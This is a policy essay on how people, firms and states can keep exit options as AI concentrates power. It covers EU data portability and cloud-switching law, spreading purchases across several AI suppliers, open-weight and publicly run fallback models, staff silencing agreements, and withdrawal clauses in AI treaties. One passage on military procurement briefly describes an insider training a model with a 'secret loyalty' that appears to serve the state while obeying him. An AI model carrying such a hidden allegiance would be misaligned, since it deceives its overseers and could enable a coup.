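European law gives people several rights to take their data elsewhere. One of them, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets a person get the personal data she has given a company in machine-readable form and pass it to another company. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically, with her consent or under a contract. It does not cover what the company has inferred about her, so a chatbot user could take the messages she wrote, but probably not the profile that the provider built from them.

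Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that users have no real exit because they cannot take the understanding a system builds up over months of conversation to a competitor. She wants people to be able to move this context as they would move a phone number. Her argument somewhat overstates the problem, since users of the main chatbots can download their conversations and give them to a rival. But another model may make poor use of an old chat log, whereas a phone number works the same way on every network. A file holding years of someone's confidences would also expose them to anyone who seized that person's laptop.

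The Digital Markets Act requires "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms, to give users continuous, free access to their data and bars them from obstructing switching. The rules cover 23 services, according to a European Commission report, and none is a stand-alone AI model. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* reports that in April 2026 the Commission saw no need to amend the law yet, but said the law could cover AI that is built into a listed service or counts as a virtual assistant. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the Commission to list the dominant AI assistants now.

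The Commission has moved further on cloud computing, which most AI services run on. In June it said Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should become gatekeepers, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026). It planned to make this official in November, according to a draft decision reported in Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026). A gatekeeper has six months to comply, so customers would not benefit before about May 2027.

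Businesses already have a right to switch cloud providers under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unworkable, and it must keep the service running during the move. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge only the direct costs of the move, and after that it may not charge for the move at all.

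The EU Data Act's switching rules cover both software and raw computing power, and both old and new contracts, according to *Switching between data processing services*, a fact sheet from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. But lawyers still disagree about which online software counts, as Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains, so it is uncertain how far the rules apply to AI models sold online. It is also unclear whether customers can end a fixed-term contract early or can only require the provider to transfer their data.

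A provider does not have to hand over its trade secrets. A company that paid to adapt a closed AI model could probably take its own training examples when it switches providers, but not the adapted model. Providers of raw computing power must help a customer get equivalent performance elsewhere. Software providers mainly have to offer open interfaces and export the data.

The Digital Omnibus could weaken the right to switch. Drafts from this summer would exempt heavily adapted services and smaller providers' services from most switching rules if the contract was signed by 12 September 2025. They would also explicitly allow "proportionate" penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that two European Parliament committees want to delete the exemptions, partly because providers might relabel standard products as custom-made to avoid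 the rules.

Penalties for leaving a contract early could cancel out the benefit of free switching. In the earlier example, an AI provider could raise its price by $20,000 a month before a firm would leave, and half of that came from a moving cost of $120,000, spread over a year. If the Data Act cut the moving cost to $90,000, the provider could still raise its price by $17,500 a month. If the contract also had a $60,000 early-exit penalty, the provider could raise it by $22,500 a month, which is $2,500 more than in the original example.

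AI companies can lobby against European law but cannot repeal it. The right to switch also helps customers who stay, because a provider that could easily lose them has to be more careful about prices and quality. But the right depends on the provider being able to cooperate. In the June suspension, Anthropic's users lost Fable 5 on the day of the American order, so two months' notice would not have helped them.

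### Spare suppliers and public fallbacks

A hospital can prepare for such an order by using several suppliers. Suppose it buys from three AI companies, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 1 in 8,000. But if all three are American, and there is a 2 per cent chance that year that the US government orders every American company to stop serving foreigners, the chance of losing all three rises to at least 1 in 50. The number of suppliers matters less than whether one government, cloud company or shared component could stop them all.

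Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several companies, partly because somebody inside an AI company could train a system to obey him while it appears to serve the state (a "secret loyalty"). If the army's drones came from three companies, he would control only some of them. That might still be enough for a coup, but the other drones could resist.

Having several suppliers restrains the companies but not the government that buys from them, and it could even free the government from a useful restraint. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, President Trump could drop the company more easily because other companies sold similar models. To stop a president from avoiding limits on military AI by changing supplier, a legislature would have to write those limits into law.

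Public buyers can also use their contracts to protect exit options. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* suggests that European governments, which spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, should ask suppliers of closed systems for a way to leave. It also suggests that they favour European open-weight models where control matters most, such as in cybersecurity and public services. But it opposes a general duty to buy open models, because closed ones will often be better and a poor public service could discredit the whole effort. It also warns against relying on Mistral, Europe's leading developer, as the only alternative.

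A hospital that wants an open-weight model as its fallback has to download it, own or reserve the hardware to run it, connect it to the hospital's records and test it regularly, much as it tests a backup generator. Most of the time this looks like wasted money, so hospitals may not do it unless a law or an insurer requires it.

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so the Centre for Future Generations proposes tiered release, in which developers need stronger evidence of safety before publishing more capable models. But whoever sets the tiers would have considerable power over which exit options exist, and a government could call a model unsafe because its political opponents were using it.

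Governments or communities could also run AI services themselves. Stanger proposes that public libraries host small AI systems trained on local records. Each system would have a limited purpose and limited computing power, and would shut down after a few years unless a local board voted to renew it. She estimates that 100 to 150 founding institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each. Philanthropists could pay for this. A full federal version would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years.

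The libraries would give people an AI service that no company could withdraw, and a say in how it works. But a model trained to answer questions about a county's land deeds cannot replace the one a local business uses for programming. The federal version would also depend on a government that might turn against it. In March 2025 Trump ordered deep cuts to the federal agency that funds libraries, and it took a court case to reverse them. Local boards and private donors would make the system harder to close, but probably smaller.

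Prewitt (2025) argues in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* that the problem with public AI is accountability, because a state that controlled the most powerful models might stop needing its citizens' approval. Prewitt thinks that neither public AI nor open models would be enough alone, and wants groups of people to bargain collectively over their data as well. For example, a national hospital system could refuse to share its patients' records with AI companies and use the records to train its own specialised model.

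An AI company loses nothing when one patient withholds her records, but it might pay a lot for access to a whole country's. Withholding records together would be a kind of collective exit that also helps patients who have never heard of it. Prewitt admits that there are few successful precedents. Collective exit would also work only for data that AI companies want and cannot get elsewhere, and a member who disagreed with the group might have to go along with it, as in a union.

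### Letting AI staff leave and speak

Non-compete agreements stop people from working for a rival after they leave. California refuses to enforce most of them, which helped OpenAI's staff in 2023, but many other places enforce them. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all of them nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck the rule down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

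Banning non-competes makes it easier for a researcher to leave a company she thinks is reckless, but also to take what she knows to a more reckless one. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law partly address this risk, since they restrict what she can pass on but still let her work. They are hard to enforce against ideas in her head, but a non-compete would restrict a worried safety researcher as much as a careless one.

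Some agreements let people leave but keep them quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the promise.

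The public and the remaining staff learn very little from a silent departure. If ten safety researchers leave and have promised not to say why, outsiders might assume they got better offers. Law could prevent this by making such promises unenforceable when someone reports a serious danger, while still protecting technical secrets. A California law passed in 2025 protected some employees of large AI developers from punishment for reporting catastrophic risks. People who warn the public instead of the authorities generally have less protection.

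A company cannot cancel these rules, so they are stronger than its own promises. Whether they help anyone besides the staff depends on what the staff want, as the revolt at OpenAI showed.

### Leaving an AI agreement

States may also want a way out of any treaty that limits dangerous AI. A right to withdraw would give an international AI authority a reason to treat its members fairly, and would make it harder for the authority to become a world government. Most arms control treaties include such a right. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state can leave on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

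North Korea used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The clause requires three months' notice, but North Korea had given notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal took effect, so it claimed that it needed to give only one more day. A member could leave an AI treaty just as abruptly.

A longer notice period would help if inspections continued throughout it. Suppose a country needs nine months after leaving to build a forbidden model. With three months' notice, other states have a year to respond, and with twelve months' notice they have 21 months. Members could also agree in advance that any state that leaves must give up the chips it received under the treaty. None of this would stop a government that expelled the inspectors on the first day, but the expulsion would make its intentions plain.

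Human rights treaties need the opposite approach, because a government that withdraws from one can take away its citizens' right to leave the country. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects that right, has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1997, the UN replied that it could not leave unless every other member agreed. North Korea later resumed reporting to the committee that monitors the Covenant. It did not let its people leave, but it remained formally bound to do so, which gives other governments and exiles a legal basis for objecting.

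### How the protections compare

"The actor" in this table means whichever government, company or international body the measure should restrain.

| Measure | Who must uphold it | Can the actor revoke it? | Does it help those who stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to leave | The citizen's own government | Yes, in practice | Yes, if the ruler needs them |
| Ban on returning refugees | The country of refuge | No, but it can put pressure on that country | Yes, by making a threat to leave more credible |
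| Travel papers from another state | The states that issue and accept them | No | Very little |
| Limits on linking databases | The government and its courts | Yes, except for data nobody collected | Yes |
| Protection for encryption | Governments, courts and app makers | Partly; free software is hard to remove | Yes, mostly by helping them organise |
| Spyware export controls | Exporting countries | No, but it can buy elsewhere | Somewhat |
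| Data portability and switching | Regulators where the customer lives | A company cannot | Yes, if the provider fears losing them |
| Several AI suppliers | The buyer | A supplier cannot | Yes, if one order cannot stop them all |
| Open-weight fallback | Whoever holds a copy and the hardware | Not for existing copies | Yes, though the model ages |
| Publicly run fallback | Its funders and local boards | A company cannot; a government could cut funding | Yes |
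| Limits on non-competes and silencing terms | Legislatures and courts | A company cannot | Depends on what the staff want |
| Withdrawal clause in an AI treaty | The member states | Not without their agreement | Only if their government uses it for them |

The right to leave and limits on databases would help the most people, but a ruler can revoke both in his own country. The protections he can't revoke mostly help people who have already left or who can afford to prepare.

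### Could a government simply repeal them?

Legal protections for exit may last only as long as nobody powerful wants to remove them, because a government strong enough to concentrate power with AI could presumably also change the law. Such a government could ban encrypted apps, merge its databases and close the border in a week.

Forethought doubts that a leader could remove all of its proposed safeguards alone. For example, a president's objection would not by itself end a legislature's oversight of AI projects. Forethought also argues that leaders may think seriously about seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. If so, a protection that a determined ruler could eventually repeal might still keep him from trying. This is plausible for an elected president who needs allies, but much less so for an established dictator.

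Some exits are outside a ruler's legal reach. He cannot repeal another country's asylum law, and a rival state may protect his critics precisely because he objects. But that protection is unreliable, because rival states tend to welcome engineers more readily than labourers and may hand over an exile in exchange for a better deal on gas or weapons.

An open-weight model is hard to destroy once many people have copies. A government could ban it and seize servers in the country's data centres, but other copies would survive on private computers and abroad. The government could more easily control the hardware needed to run a large model, because that hardware is expensive and its electricity use is noticeable. People might keep a small model that fits on a laptop but lose the use of a better one.

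Moving assets abroad keeps them safe from the ruler, but the host country can still freeze them. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, and they could do the same to an exile's savings or a company's data centre. Choosing a host with independent courts reduces this risk, as does splitting the assets between two countries.

Such assets can also help people who stay. Russian journalists set up the news site Meduza in Latvia in 2014. Russia has since blocked the site and banned its work, but readers in Russia can still reach it through a VPN. The Russian government cannot close the office in Latvia, though it can threaten the journalists' relatives in Russia more easily than it can threaten the office.

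All these exits take time to prepare. East Germany began sealing the border around West Berlin on the night of 12 August 1961, and anyone who had planned to cross the following week was too late. A hospital needs a working copy of its fallback model before it is ordered to switch off the main one, and an exile needs travel papers before her passport expires.
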